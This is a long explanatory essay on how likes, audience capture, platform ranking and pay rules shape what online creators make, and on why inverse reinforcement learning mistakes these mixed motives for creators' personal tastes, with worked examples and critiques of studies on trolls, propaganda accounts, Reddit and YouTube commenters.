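Serra-Garcia's writers knew what they were aiming for. Creators more often have to discover it by posting something and seeing what happens, which makes feedback a form of learning. The simplest model of such learning comes from reinforcement learning:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $Q$ is the reward the creator expects from some kind of post, $r$ is the reward it brings, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast expectations change. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a creator expects 10 likes for a joke but receives 50, she will expect 14 next time. Jokes then become more attractive relative to everything else she might post.

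Björn Lindström and colleagues tested a model of this family in 2021 on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. In their model, people who are getting likes quickly should post again sooner, because they miss more likes with each hour they wait, up to the point where posting sooner is no longer worth the effort. Posting patterns on several platforms fitted this model, and a small online experiment that varied the number of likes supported it. Srinivasan more cautiously says the behaviour is consistent with users valuing likes. In 2024, Ana da Silva Pinho and colleagues applied a similar approach to Instagram and found that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. The Twitter lottery, which used a different method and far more people, also supports the general claim that engagement leads people to post more.

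William Brady and colleagues, also in 2021, studied what people post rather than how often, focusing on moral outrage. They followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. The Twitter data alone can't establish that the feedback caused this, because a week of infuriating news could increase both the outrage and the likes and retweets it receives. Two experiments with 240 people in total had similar results and are less open to that objection.

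Brady and colleagues also found that people matched the usual level of outrage in their network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to the likes they received. An observer who measured the audience's influence by how closely behaviour tracked likes would think these users were unusually independent, but they may have learned what was expected by watching others.

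None of this requires anyone's tastes to change. In the formula for the audience component, likes can change the performer's belief, $P(y \mid a)$, without changing the value of the reaction, $v(y)$. For example, a man who has always wanted to be popular may write more angry tweets after learning that they are popular, without being any angrier than before.

### Audience capture

Sometimes, though, people suspect that the anger has become real. *Audience capture* is the process in which a performer's own tastes move towards whatever viewers rewarded. (People also use the phrase for creators who feel trapped into giving viewers what they want. But a trapped creator would drop the act if the audience left, while a captured one would carry on.)

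Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Munger retells a story by the media commentator Ben Smith about a young BuzzFeed reporter who had a reputation for doing anything for a short video. He went on to livestream vile public stunts on YouTube, and finally attended the storming of the US Capitol. Munger describes such people as "puppets dancing to marionette strings held by thousands of viewers". This is a claim that viewers control what performers do, which could be true whether or not the performers enjoy it. The reporter may have come to believe in what he was doing, done it all for the views, or always been inclined that way and found the right audience online. People also tell this story because he ended up at the Capitol, while creators whose tastes didn't change rarely get written about.

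*Learning to Like the Likes and the Hate*, a 2026 ethnography based on fieldwork and interviews with successful creators, is closer to systematic evidence. Going viral can be unpleasant because strangers send hateful comments, yet many creators describe it as pleasurable or even addictive. The study argues that they have to learn to enjoy it, much as people learn to enjoy the effects of a drug, by interpreting the platform's numbers together with other creators.

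If that is right, a creator's taste for attention changes. That taste is $v(y)$ in the formula and belongs to the audience component. A creator can become hooked on views without coming to like the stunts that bring them. Audience capture in the strict sense requires the personal component to change, so that the creator would do the stunts even if they expected no one to watch.

Srinivasan's results give a small reason to doubt capture. The rise in posting after a viral hit faded over the following month, which looks more like excitement or a hope of repeating the success than a lasting new fondness for posting. This is weak evidence because one hit is a much smaller influence than years of applause, and posting is not the same as enjoying a particular activity. Capture is still possible, since arguing for a view may really change people's minds, as the dissonance explanation holds, and people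 do grow fond of things they have practised and become good at.

For a convincing test, researchers would randomly reward creators for one activity over another, for long enough to matter, and then see what they chose when no recording was possible. None of the experiments above did this. They provide good evidence that attention changes how much people post, and reasonable evidence that it changes what they post. The evidence that it changes what people like to do unseen is still mostly anecdotal.

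Even the possibility of such a change makes it hard to treat the personal component as fixed. Take the pool builder from earlier, for whom the digging itself was worth −3, so that he would dig about 5% of the time without a camera. Suppose that after five years of applause he minds digging less, and it is worth −1. He would now dig unfilmed about 27% of the time. The whole −1 counts as personal, even though viewers' applause raised it from −3.

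So an observer who asks what the builder would pursue unseen also has to specify when. Someone who wants to help him today should use the −1, since a taste he acquired from an audience is still his. Someone who wants to know what men like him generally enjoy would do better to use the −3, because most of them have never had an audience. An observer who fits a single reward to all five years of footage will get some average of the two, which may describe him badly at both the start and the end of that period.

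What a performer does after switching off the camera shows only what he likes now, not what he liked before he had viewers. Evidence from before the first upload is therefore especially valuable. John Plant, for example, says he spent years building huts with nobody watching. Most creators have no such record because they began recording themselves when they began performing.

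## How ranking and pay rules change what creators make

Platforms normally distribute attention by rules that determine who sees a video and, on some platforms, how much each view pays. A change in these rules can lead creators to make different videos even if neither viewers' preferences nor the creators' own tastes have changed.

### From a metric to the next video

The process starts with a metric, a number that the platform's engineers try to raise. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues list the usual metrics, including how often people click, how long they watch and how often they come back. These suit a company that sells advertising, but they are rough measures of what viewers value. A viewer may finish a cooking video because she enjoyed it or because she was still waiting for the recipe.

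Software then ranks videos by their predicted performance on the metric. It has to be very selective because people upload about 34 million videos a day to TikTok alone (Chen, Li and Preuss, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). TikTok's main feed relies on signals such as watch time, comments and shares, according to *I Was Told to Come Back and Share This* (2026), a study of people who describe near-death experiences on the site.

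Afterwards the creator sees some of the results, typically as counts of views, likes and comments. She cannot tell from a low view count alone whether viewers disliked her video or the software hardly showed it to anyone. She therefore needs a theory of how the ranking works, which researchers call a *folk theory*. TikTok users often assume that engagement, posting time and many hashtags all help, according to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). Creators also discuss the ranking with each other, which researchers call "algorithmic gossip". Some respond by posting rapidly or making videos designed to draw comments. Viewers' reactions to the new videos then give the software more data, and the process repeats.

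This means that the platform component, like the audience component, depends on what the performer believes:

$$U_{\text{platform}}(a) = \sum_x \hat{P}(x \mid a)\, w(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible result of the ranking and pay rules, such as a certain reach or income, and $w(x)$ is how much the creator values it. $\hat{P}(x \mid a)$ is the probability of $x$ under her theory if she takes action $a$, and the real probability may be quite different.

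### When the theory is wrong

Creators' folk theories about ranking easily go wrong because creators see few results and change many things at once. Suppose a creator's most popular video happens to be one she posted at dawn. She may get up early to post for the next year, even if posting time doesn't affect ranking. An observer who knows how the ranking works will see no advantage in posting at dawn and may conclude that she loves early mornings. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to know how she thinks the algorithm works as well as how it actually works.

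Creators may also draw conclusions from the videos a platform recommends to them as viewers. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of those recommendations on a large video platform they call Platform V. For eight days in January 2021, the platform removed a random 15% of its most popular creators from some users' feeds and left other users' feeds unchanged. In a sample of about 100,000 people who both watched and posted videos, those with altered feeds watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more than those with unchanged feeds. Their videos attracted about as many likes, comments and shares as the other group's.

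Platform V does not pay people to upload videos, so direct pay cannot explain the increase. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment cannot separate. People who watched less may have had more time to film. Or they may have seen less popular creators in their feeds and decided that they had a decent chance of success themselves. If so, their reasoning was faulty, because the experiment changed what they saw but gave their own videos no advantage over the comparison group's. Either way, the extra uploads reflect the effect of a ranking rule and do not show that anyone had grown fonder of making videos.

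A creator can also have a theory about the algorithm and not act on it. In Shim and Jhaver (2026), *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, 584 creators considered how they would respond to a hateful comment. They thought replying would most help their standing with the recommendation algorithm, and deleting would most help their emotional safety. Their expectations about safety and about how they would look to their audience predicted which response they favoured, but their expectations about the algorithm did not. In terms of the formula, they believed their choice would affect $x$, but $w(x)$ may have been too small to matter. The survey covered only intentions towards a hypothetical comment, and people probably think less about reach when someone has just insulted them than when they are planning a video. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that creators do something to improve their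 ranking just because it might have that effect.

### Competing to be shown

A creator's exposure also depends on what other creators make. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) models this as a contest in which each producer chooses the quality of one piece of content, and higher quality costs more to produce. The platform ranks the pieces by quality and shows the one in place $i$ with probability $p_i$. For our purposes, "quality" can mean anything that moves a video up the ranking, including shock value.

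Suppose there are only two producers, being shown is worth 1 to each of them, and quality $q$ costs $q$. Neither can settle on a fixed quality, because the other could beat it by a tiny margin. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, both therefore choose at random from a range. If $F(q)$ is the chance that the rival's quality is below $q$, a producer who chooses $q$ can expect

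$$p_2 + (p_1 - p_2)\,F(q) - q$$

A producer will choose at random only if every quality in the range gives her the same expected payoff. Zero quality gives her $p_2$, so the other two terms must cancel, and $F(q) = q/(p_1 - p_2)$. Each producer is then equally likely to choose any quality from 0 to $p_1 - p_2$, and the average quality is $(p_1 - p_2)/2$.

If the platform shows the better piece 90% of the time and the worse piece 10% of the time, average quality is 0.4. If the split is 60% and 40%, average quality is 0.1. The producers have the same tastes and share the same total exposure in both cases, but they put four times as much into quality under the first ranking rule. An observer comparing platforms that used these two rules might wrongly conclude that people on the first were more dedicated. The same mistake is possible within one platform, because two producers with identical tastes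 will usually produce work of different quality.

If the platform shows both pieces equally often, neither producer has a reason to spend anything on quality. Chen, Li and Preuss reach a similar conclusion in a model with many creators and viewers. A creator with ability $\theta$ who puts in effort $e$ makes a video of quality $q = \theta e$. His payoff is $u(X) - e$, where $X$ is the attention he receives and $u(X)$ is its value to him. Suppose the platform considers only relevance and shows football fans every football video regardless of quality. Effort then has no effect on $X$, so the creator puts in none, and viewers stay away because they expect bad videos.

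A quality threshold partly solves the problem. Suppose the platform shows a video only if its quality is at least 20, and the resulting attention is worth 10 to any creator. Reaching the threshold takes effort of $20/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the creator's ability, so creators with an ability below 2 don't try. A creator with an ability of 2 puts in an effort of 10, and one with an ability of 4 needs only 5. Nobody goes above 20, since better videos would bring no more viewers. The more talented creator therefore looks rather lazy, although he values attention as much as the other does.

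The platform can get more effort from talented creators by setting a higher threshold and promoting qualifying videos to people who normally watch something else. Chen and colleagues find that even the most profitable algorithm in their model recommends some videos that are not worth the viewer's time, because the exposure encourages creators to work harder.

The model has no personal component, since its creators do nothing unless it brings them attention or, in a later version, money. In reality, many people put effort into videos that hardly anyone watches, so effort would probably not collapse completely under a relevance-only rule. Chen and colleagues include both the satisfaction of being seen and income from sponsors in $u(X)$. A forecast they cite puts sponsored content at 59% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, compared with about 24% for payments from platforms,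 so exposure can be worth a good deal of money even where the platform pays little.

### Pay per click in a Kenyan newsroom

The best direct evidence on the effects of a pay rule comes from written news. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-month experiment at an ad-funded Kenyan news site that aimed to provide good local news. The site's freelance writers chose their own topics and submitted as many articles as they liked, and editors published anything that met a minimum standard.

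The main sample was 217 writers, randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, 72 writers stayed on the existing flat fee of 100 shillings (about $0.96) per published article. In the second, 74 moved to pay per click. The other 71 could choose between the two contracts, and 31% of them chose pay per click. The site did not tell writers that they were in an experiment, and editors did not know which contract each writer had.

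Under pay per click, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. From 400 to 800 views, it earned 125 shillings per thousand, so an article with 800 views earned the same as the flat fee. Each further thousand views added only 12 shillings. The site set these rates so that writers whose articles drew the usual traffic could expect to earn about as much as before, but the new contract was much riskier and would have paid nothing for 27% of past articles.

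| | Average on the flat fee | Effect of pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | down 0.46 (74%) |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | up 771 (107%) |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | up 33 points |
| Share of articles about local news | 62% | down 19 points |
| Minutes spent on an article, by the writer's own estimate | 31 | up 8 |
| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | no significant change |
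| Earnings per writer per day | 62 shillings | down 30 shillings (49%) |

Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, and the articles became 58% more negative, measured by their balance of positive and negative words. The articles also seemed to become more toxic, but stricter tests did not confirm this.

Balbuzanov and colleagues explain the drop in output with a model in which a writer chooses how many articles to write and how much effort to put into each. On a flat fee, extra effort earns her nothing, so she does the minimum. Suppose instead that each view pays $\beta$, one unit of effort brings one more view, and the burden of effort $e$, measured in money, is $c_1 e^2$ per article. She then works harder until the added burden of one more view equals $\beta$, which happens at $e = \beta/(2c_1)$. But her pay for each article is now uncertain, so a writer who dislikes risk may submit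 fewer of them. The results fit this account, since output fell sharply among writers who had described themselves as cautious and hardly at all among those comfortable with risk, although only 58.5% of writers had answered the question. An observer who didn't know about the contract might think the cautious writers had lost interest in journalism.

The political share of articles almost doubled under pay-per-click, but total output fell by about three-quarters. Taken at face value, those figures imply that pay-per-click writers published only about half as many political articles as they would have on the flat fee, and cut other topics proportionally more. The larger political share is therefore not good evidence that the writers had become more interested in politics.

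Some of the gap arose because the flat-fee writers wrote less about politics during the experiment. Balbuzanov and colleagues suggest that the pay-per-click writers may have got to the political stories first, leaving fewer for the flat-fee writers because editors often rejected duplicates. If so, the 33-point gap overstates the new contract's effect on the writers who had it, because the contract also affected those who did not. The experiment also began less than a month after a disputed presidential election, which the Supreme Court annulled, so politics was probably attracting more readers than usual.

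The writers do not seem to have understood well what drew those readers. All of them could see their articles' view counts, and the site asked them to predict the views for each new article. Flat-fee writers were wrong by about 6,200 views on average, although their typical article drew only about 1,300. Pay per click did not make the predictions more accurate, even though it tied the writers' income to views. Political and national stories attracted more readers, but the predictions barely reflected this. Nobody paid the writers for accurate predictions, and some may have guessed high to flatter themselves. They still moved towards the topics that drew readers, so perhaps they had a sense of what would do well even though they could not predict how many views it would get.

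The experiment measures what happens when one pay rule replaces another. It cannot show what the writers would have covered unpaid, because the flat fee is also a pay rule and favours quick, frequent articles. But the flat fee is the same for every topic, so the flat-fee writers' choice of topics is probably closer to their own interests. They could still see their view counts, though, and may have chosen some topics because they enjoyed watching the counts rise.

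### What a click count misses

The Kenyan editors rated articles for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and found them no worse when writers were paid per click. Serra-Garcia's freelancers left out details when their tips depended on clicks or shares, but did not make more factual errors.

Serra-Garcia found that people who saw only a summary written for clicks or shares still learned less, scoring six to seven percentage points lower on questions about the research. The gap was largest on questions about who had taken part in the study, where 38% of answers were correct, compared with 51% for the informative summaries. Readers of the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended a behaviour when the research had only hinted at a benefit.

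The attention-seeking summaries persuaded more people to click, and those who clicked learned more. But about three-quarters of readers did not click, and a platform that counts clicks would record the increase but miss that most readers were worse informed. The higher click rate is therefore poor evidence that readers as a whole preferred these summaries. It also does not show what the writers would have included without the tip.

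### More advertising, less mainstream content

Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found that when a rule allowed more advertising on YouTube, creators moved away from the content that gets the most views, even though creators who live on advertising might be expected to favor it.

In 2015, YouTube allowed only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but any number in a longer one. Most YouTubers did not know this until November of that year, when YouTube introduced a tool that made it obvious. Kerkhof studied about a million videos by German YouTubers and compared the YouTubers who then made more videos of at least ten minutes with those who did not.

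A simple comparison could mislead, because the YouTubers who cared most about money were probably the most eager to make longer videos. Kerkhof therefore used the typical length of each person's videos before November 2015 as an instrumental variable. Reaching ten minutes was easier for someone whose videos usually ran nine minutes than for someone whose videos ran three, and neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind. Being able to show more ads reduced the probability that a video duplicated mainstream content, the kind that attracts the most views, by about 20 percentage points, or roughly half the original level.

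Kerkhof's explanation is that ads put viewers off, much as a higher price would. Many YouTubers make mainstream videos, so viewers tired of ads can easily go elsewhere, but fans of an unusual subject have fewer alternatives. Suppose each ad break earns $4 per thousand views. With one break, a mainstream video with 100,000 views earns $400, and a niche video with 60,000 views earns $240. If both videos have three breaks, and the extra ads drive away half of the mainstream viewers but only a tenth of the niche viewers, the mainstream video earns $600 and the niche video earns $648. A YouTuber who cares only about money should then switch to the niche, even though its potential audience is smaller.

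Other results fit this account. The effect came from YouTubers with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had enough viewers to make more ads worthwhile, and audiences became less likely to come and go. Kerkhof also points to earlier research by Sun and Zhu, who found that bloggers on a Chinese site moved *towards* mainstream topics when the site began sharing advertising revenue. The ads there were unobtrusive, so bloggers could seek a large audience without worrying that ads would drive it away. The desire for advertising income can therefore push creators towards or away from mainstream topics, depending on how much the ads annoy people.

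Both the working paper and the published version, Kerkhof (2024), present avoiding competition only as a plausible mechanism. One alternative is that people who need to fill ten minutes choose different subjects, whether or not they add more ads. Kerkhof reports a range of checks on the method and no evidence for other economic mechanisms, but the effects of length and ads are hard to separate because a video's length determines how many ads it can carry. The opportunity to show more ads helps explain why the YouTubers moved away from the mainstream when they did. Videos with more ad breaks also drew more views, but YouTubers who wanted only views could have made that move at any time.

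A YouTuber who cares only about advertising income can have good reason to give up popular subjects for an obscure one. Viewers will probably take the switch as a sign that she is following her passion, and they may be right, but the switch alone doesn't show it.

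## What reward inference recovers from a performance

When a YouTuber changes subject, viewers who assume she is passionate about the new one are guessing at her goals from what she does on camera. Reward inference calculates a person's goals from behavior instead, but it can go wrong in the same way. It can even lead an observer to conclude that a creator enjoys something she dislikes.

Take a creator who films herself working on people's houses. For each video she does either a plain repair, such as mending a gutter, or a spectacular build, such as a treehouse with a slide. She likes mending gutters, so the build is worth 1 less to her personally. But she expects viewers to admire it more, which is worth 1.5 to her, and the platform's ranking and pay rules add another 1:

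$$U(\text{build}) - U(\text{repair}) = \underbrace{-1}_{\text{personal}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{audience}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{platform}} = 1.5$$

Under the noisy-choice rule, she chooses the build with probability $e^{1.5}/(1+e^{1.5})$, or about 0.82.

She prefers repairs, and would choose a build only about 27% of the time if nobody were going to see the result. But builds make up 82% of her videos. An observer who ignores the viewers converts that share into a utility difference of +1.5 and concludes that she likes spectacular builds.

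The observer's estimate is correct for the sum of the three components, but it differs from the personal component by the amount the audience and platform contribute, which here is 2.5. The estimate has the wrong sign whenever that contribution outweighs the creator's dislike. More footage would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. With 100 videos, a 95% interval would run from about 1 to 2, and with 10,000 videos, from about 1.45 to 1.55.

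### Viewers as part of the environment

Whether an observer makes this mistake depends on how the model represents viewers. If the state includes the view count as a result of the creator's actions, the observer can estimate how much reward the creator gets from views. If the model leaves views out, the observer can only attribute the reward to the build itself.

Suppose a build brings 25,000 more views than a repair, and every thousand views are worth 0.1 to the creator, counting admiration and income together. The extra views are then worth 2.5 to her. The first observer ignores views and infers that she prefers builds by 1.5. A second observer records the views and assumes that she cares about nothing else, so he divides 1.5 by 25 and infers that a thousand views are worth 0.06 to her. Both inferences fit her past videos equally well, but they lead to different predictions once circumstances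 change.

| Probability of a build | Same audience and rules | Builds bring half as many extra views | Camera off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the creator does | 82% | 56% | 27% |
| First observer: "she likes builds" | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Second observer: "she wants views" | 82% | 68% | 50% |

The second observer does better because he knows that an unfilmed build has lost its main attraction. He still undervalues views because his model leaves out the performer's dislike of building. A third observer who allowed for both motives would know only that the personal value of a build, plus 25 times the value of a thousand views, equals 1.5. A personal value of −1 with a thousand views valued at 0.1 fits this equation, but so does a personal value of +1 with a thousand views valued at 0.02. To choose between them, she would need more evidence, such as footage made under different ranking or pay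 rules.

People who simulate social media users avoid this problem because they write the rewards themselves. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) uses language models as the simulated users and has separate rewards for social interaction, seeking information and self-presentation. It counts the likes and dislikes on a user's posts as part of the self-presentation reward. An observer of real users sees only the behaviour that their combined motives produce.

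Treating views as part of the environment also requires an assumption about what the creator expects, usually *rational expectations*, which means that her beliefs match the real probabilities. Creators' folk theories about ranking make this assumption doubtful. If she thinks a build will bring 50,000 extra views when it really brings 25,000, the second observer will conclude that she wants each view twice as much as her choices imply given her beliefs.

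When the reward is known, an observer can sometimes infer beliefs from behavior instead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could use the directions of the serves to estimate how players thought each direction affected their chances. An observer can't assume a creator's reward in this way, because that reward is what the observer is trying to infer.

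### Many rewards, one performance

A build may also win subscribers who will watch next month's repairs, so its benefits can last well beyond one video. Rawat and Rust survey two traditions that deal with such delayed consequences, inverse reinforcement learning and a branch of economics called dynamic discrete choice, and find that they have arrived at much the same mathematics. With the noise scaled to 1, the log-odds of two actions are

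$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The quantity $Q$ is the value of an action including everything it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, $V(s')$ is the value of that state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

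The creator's choices therefore reveal differences in $Q$. To recover $r$, the observer has to subtract the value of what the creator expects to follow. If the state includes her number of subscribers, the observer can subtract the value of the new subscribers a build will bring. With only her tools and timber in the state, that value stays in the inferred $r$ and looks like a fondness for treehouses.

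A good fit to the behaviour doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of its probability. For our creator, that makes the reward about −0.2 for the build and −1.7 for the repair. These rewards reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but they are only the probabilities of her actions on a logarithmic scale.

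Nor is this the only alternative. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This reward leads to exactly the same behaviour as the original. Suppose $h(s)$ is the pleasure of having a large following. The formula moves that pleasure from having followers to the actions that tend to bring them. Nobody can tell from a creator's videos whether she makes builds to gain more of the followers she enjoys having or simply because she enjoys making builds.

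Rawat and Rust note that rewards which fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment, where the probable results of actions have changed. Switching off the camera creates such an environment because a build no longer brings anyone followers. A creator who wanted followers then has no reason to build, while one who wanted the build itself carries on.

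Economists often choose among rewards that fit the data equally well by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, they might set the reward for staying at home to zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards can fit the data perfectly but give false predictions about new conditions.

### Rewards inferred from real accounts

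Several teams have applied reward inference to what people do online. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) studies Twitter accounts that the US Congress had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a covert campaign around the 2016 presidential election. *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Geissler and Feuerriegel, 2023) adapts the same model to accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, 2025) studies Reddit users, and *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) studies YouTube commenters. These people were writing or rating rather than filming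 themselves, but most of what they did was public and drew reactions from others.

| Study | States | Actions | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luceri and colleagues | Others retweet the account, reply to it or ignore it | Tweet, retweet, reply, stay silent | 12 rewards per account |
| Geissler and Feuerriegel | A retweet, a supportive reply, an opposing reply or no reaction | Tweet, retweet, reply, do nothing | 16 rewards per account |
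| Yuan and colleagues | 12 points in a conversation, such as receiving a reply that disagrees | Start a thread, comment on a post, wait for a reply, or reply in agreement, disagreement or neither | A reward for each user, and from it a policy |
| Hoiles and colleagues | A video has more or fewer than 10,000 views after a day | Few or many comments, combined with negative, neutral or positive ratings | A range of possible utilities for each group of viewers |

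The first three studies use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which extends the noisy-choice rule to sequences of actions. The software starts with a guess at the reward, predicts how an account with that reward would behave, and adjusts the guess until the prediction matches the account's actual behavior as closely as possible.

Luceri and colleagues estimated rewards for 342 trolls and 1,981 other users, then trained a classifier to distinguish the groups by those rewards. Given a random troll and a random user from the other group, the classifier would rate the troll as more suspicious about 89% of the time. On average, trolls had higher estimated rewards for posting original tweets in every state, which the researchers took to mean that trolls focus on spreading their content regardless of feedback.

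That is more than the rewards can establish. In the version of the model that they interpret, the reward is the sum of one number for the state and another for the action. A large number for tweeting therefore raises the reward for tweeting after a retweet, after a reply and after silence, all at once. The model assumes from the start that an account's taste for tweeting does not depend on feedback, so it cannot reveal that trolls are unusual in this respect. (They also tried a non-linear version without this restriction, but the best classifier based on it did slightly worse.)

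Even if trolls do ignore feedback, that is little evidence of why they post. Someone who works for a troll farm may well post because it is their job. An employee and a zealot who each write fifty tweets a day could have the same twelve inferred rewards, even though only the zealot would keep posting without being paid.

Luceri and colleagues have better support for their suggestion that ordinary users might care more than trolls about other people's esteem. Being retweeted is a state in their model, so the method can in principle infer something like a desire for retweets, and its estimate of that desire was higher for ordinary users. But people can want retweets for esteem, to promote a cause or to sell something, and the model does not distinguish these motives.

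The data also include only moments when an account did something or somebody reacted to it, so they never show an ignored account doing nothing, such as when its owner has logged off to go for a walk. The estimated rewards are therefore a poor guide to the personal component, because they are based on comparing ways of using Twitter with each other and never with doing something else.

It is also unclear how much inferring rewards helped to detect the trolls. An earlier method that grouped accounts by their actions had failed to separate the trolls, but it was not trained on examples of known trolls and did not use other people's reactions. A fairer test would have trained the classifier on the same examples, using how often each account took each action in each state. Those frequencies might have worked as well as the inferred rewards.

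In their study of propaganda, Geissler and Feuerriegel split replies into supportive and opposing ones and used software to classify 642 accounts as human or bot. About 11% were bots. Both groups had high rewards for acting after a retweet. Bots had higher rewards for acting after supportive replies than after opposing ones, and the reverse was true for humans. They concluded that bots try to make messages go viral, while humans tend to engage in critical discussion.

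This model also adds a number for the state to a number for the action, so a high number for supportive replies equally raises the reward for every action an account might take next, including doing nothing, and leaves the odds between those actions unchanged. The bots' higher rewards after support suggest at most that bots behave as though they sought supportive replies, not that support makes them more likely to respond.

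Describing the replies as critical discussion is also a problem because Geissler and Feuerriegel trained their software to count neutral replies as opposing. A human who answers a polite question about a post could therefore look like someone drawn to argument. The division into bots and humans is uncertain too, because when they checked it with a second program on a larger set of accounts, the two programs agreed on only about 62% of the accounts.

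They also suggest that bots may be trying to get hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics. This platform motive is plausible, but the model does not include the list. The idea comes from background knowledge and press reports about the campaign, and the inferred rewards would look the same if the list did not exist. A bot's "motive" can only mean the aims of whoever wrote or runs the program.

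Finding a reward for an account is not evidence that anyone planned its posts, because the method produces rewards for any account, including one whose owner posts whatever comes to mind. Geissler and Feuerriegel nonetheless describe the rewards as the propagandists' "strategy".

Yuan and colleagues followed 662 Reddit users through about 5.9 million interactions. They compared the policies that followed from the inferred rewards, rather than the rewards themselves. Many different rewards can lead to the same policy, so comparing rewards could have made two users who behave identically look different. The policies fell into five groups. The largest, with 263 people, mostly commented directly on posts but sometimes replied to others. Another 124 were "Disagreers", who often posted disagreeing replies, especially when somebody had disagreed with them, and seldom waited for an answer. Yuan and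 colleagues write that this group's "purpose seems to be to disagree".

The finding that some people disagree a lot looks solid enough, subject to errors by the software that classified the replies, but why they disagree is less clear. On Reddit, upvotes and downvotes affect how many people see a comment. Yuan and colleagues explain this system but do not include votes among the states. A user who loves quarrels and a user who has learned that sharp rebuttals win upvotes could therefore end up with the same policy, and mistaking the second for the first would repeat the treehouse mistake.

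There is some reason to suspect that circumstances matter. Disagreers were more common in forums about news and politics, and there were none among the regulars of forums for memes, teenagers and Minecraft. But only 5 of the 45 regulars of The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, were Disagreers. Yuan and colleagues read a sample of its comments and found plenty of abuse, but users mostly agreed on the targets. Quarrelsome people may choose forums where they can quarrel, or ordinary people may quarrel more in forums where others contradict them. The Disagreers' behaviour also varied more from year to year, which fits a reaction to changing conversations slightly better than a fixed purpose.

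Hoiles and colleagues tested whether any utility function could explain the behaviour of commenters on 140,000 YouTube videos. Their model allows for *rational inattention*: paying attention takes effort, so people examine a video's popularity only as closely as is worthwhile. A group of commenters passes the test if its behaviour would be optimal under some combination of utilities and effort required to pay attention.

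Ten of the 18 video categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the full test. When Hoiles and colleagues removed the attention part of the test, all 18 passed. A plain utility function could therefore explain every category, so finding one is rather weak evidence about what commenters want.

Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but this is hard to accept as a finding about preferences. The estimated utilities were higher for popular videos whatever the group did, even when it left few comments. Also, adding the same amount to the utility of all six actions on popular videos does not change the test's conditions, so the data cannot show whether the groups get more or less utility from popular videos than from others.

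A simpler explanation is that popular videos get more comments because more people see them. The formula that Hoiles and colleagues fitted to their data predicts about 76 comments for a video with 10,000 views and about 4,400 for one with a million, or 7.6 and 4.4 comments per thousand views. If anything, each viewer seems less likely to comment when a video is popular. The preference also can't belong to any single person, because each "agent" is a crowd of strangers who happened to watch the same kind of video.

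The utilities would still be useful if they predicted behaviour, and Hoiles and colleagues report 83% accuracy. They numbered the six actions from 1 to 6 and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the actual action. Of the 18 predictions they list, 15 met this standard and 5 were exactly right. Always predicting action 5 (many comments and neutral ratings) would have met the standard in 17 cases and been exactly right in 8, although one could only know to choose that action after seeing the results.

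### When the mixture is good enough

None of this makes a mixed reward useless. In the first column of the earlier table, all the predictions are correct. An observer who thinks the creator loves treehouses will forecast her next hundred videos as accurately as one who knows that she would rather be mending a gutter, provided that the audience, the ranking rule and the pay rule all stay the same. (We can call such a fixed combination a *regime*.)

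Many practical uses of reward inference do not require knowing why people behave as they do. A platform can find troll accounts without knowing whether trolls believe what they post or are paid to post it, as long as they behave differently from other users. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Some travellers presumably take the scenic road because a passenger insists, but a reward that includes the passenger's wishes may still suit their next trip together.

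The mixture predicts the creator's next video better than the true value of her personal component does. A forecast based only on that value, −1, would give a build just a 27% chance.

But regimes change, sometimes because of the inference itself. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that trolls could start behaving like other users to avoid detection. A platform can also change its ranking rule, and a mixed reward then becomes wrong in proportion to how much the old rule contributed to it. In the table, the observer who thinks the creator likes builds is wrong by 26 percentage points when builds bring half as many extra views, and by 55 points when the camera is off.

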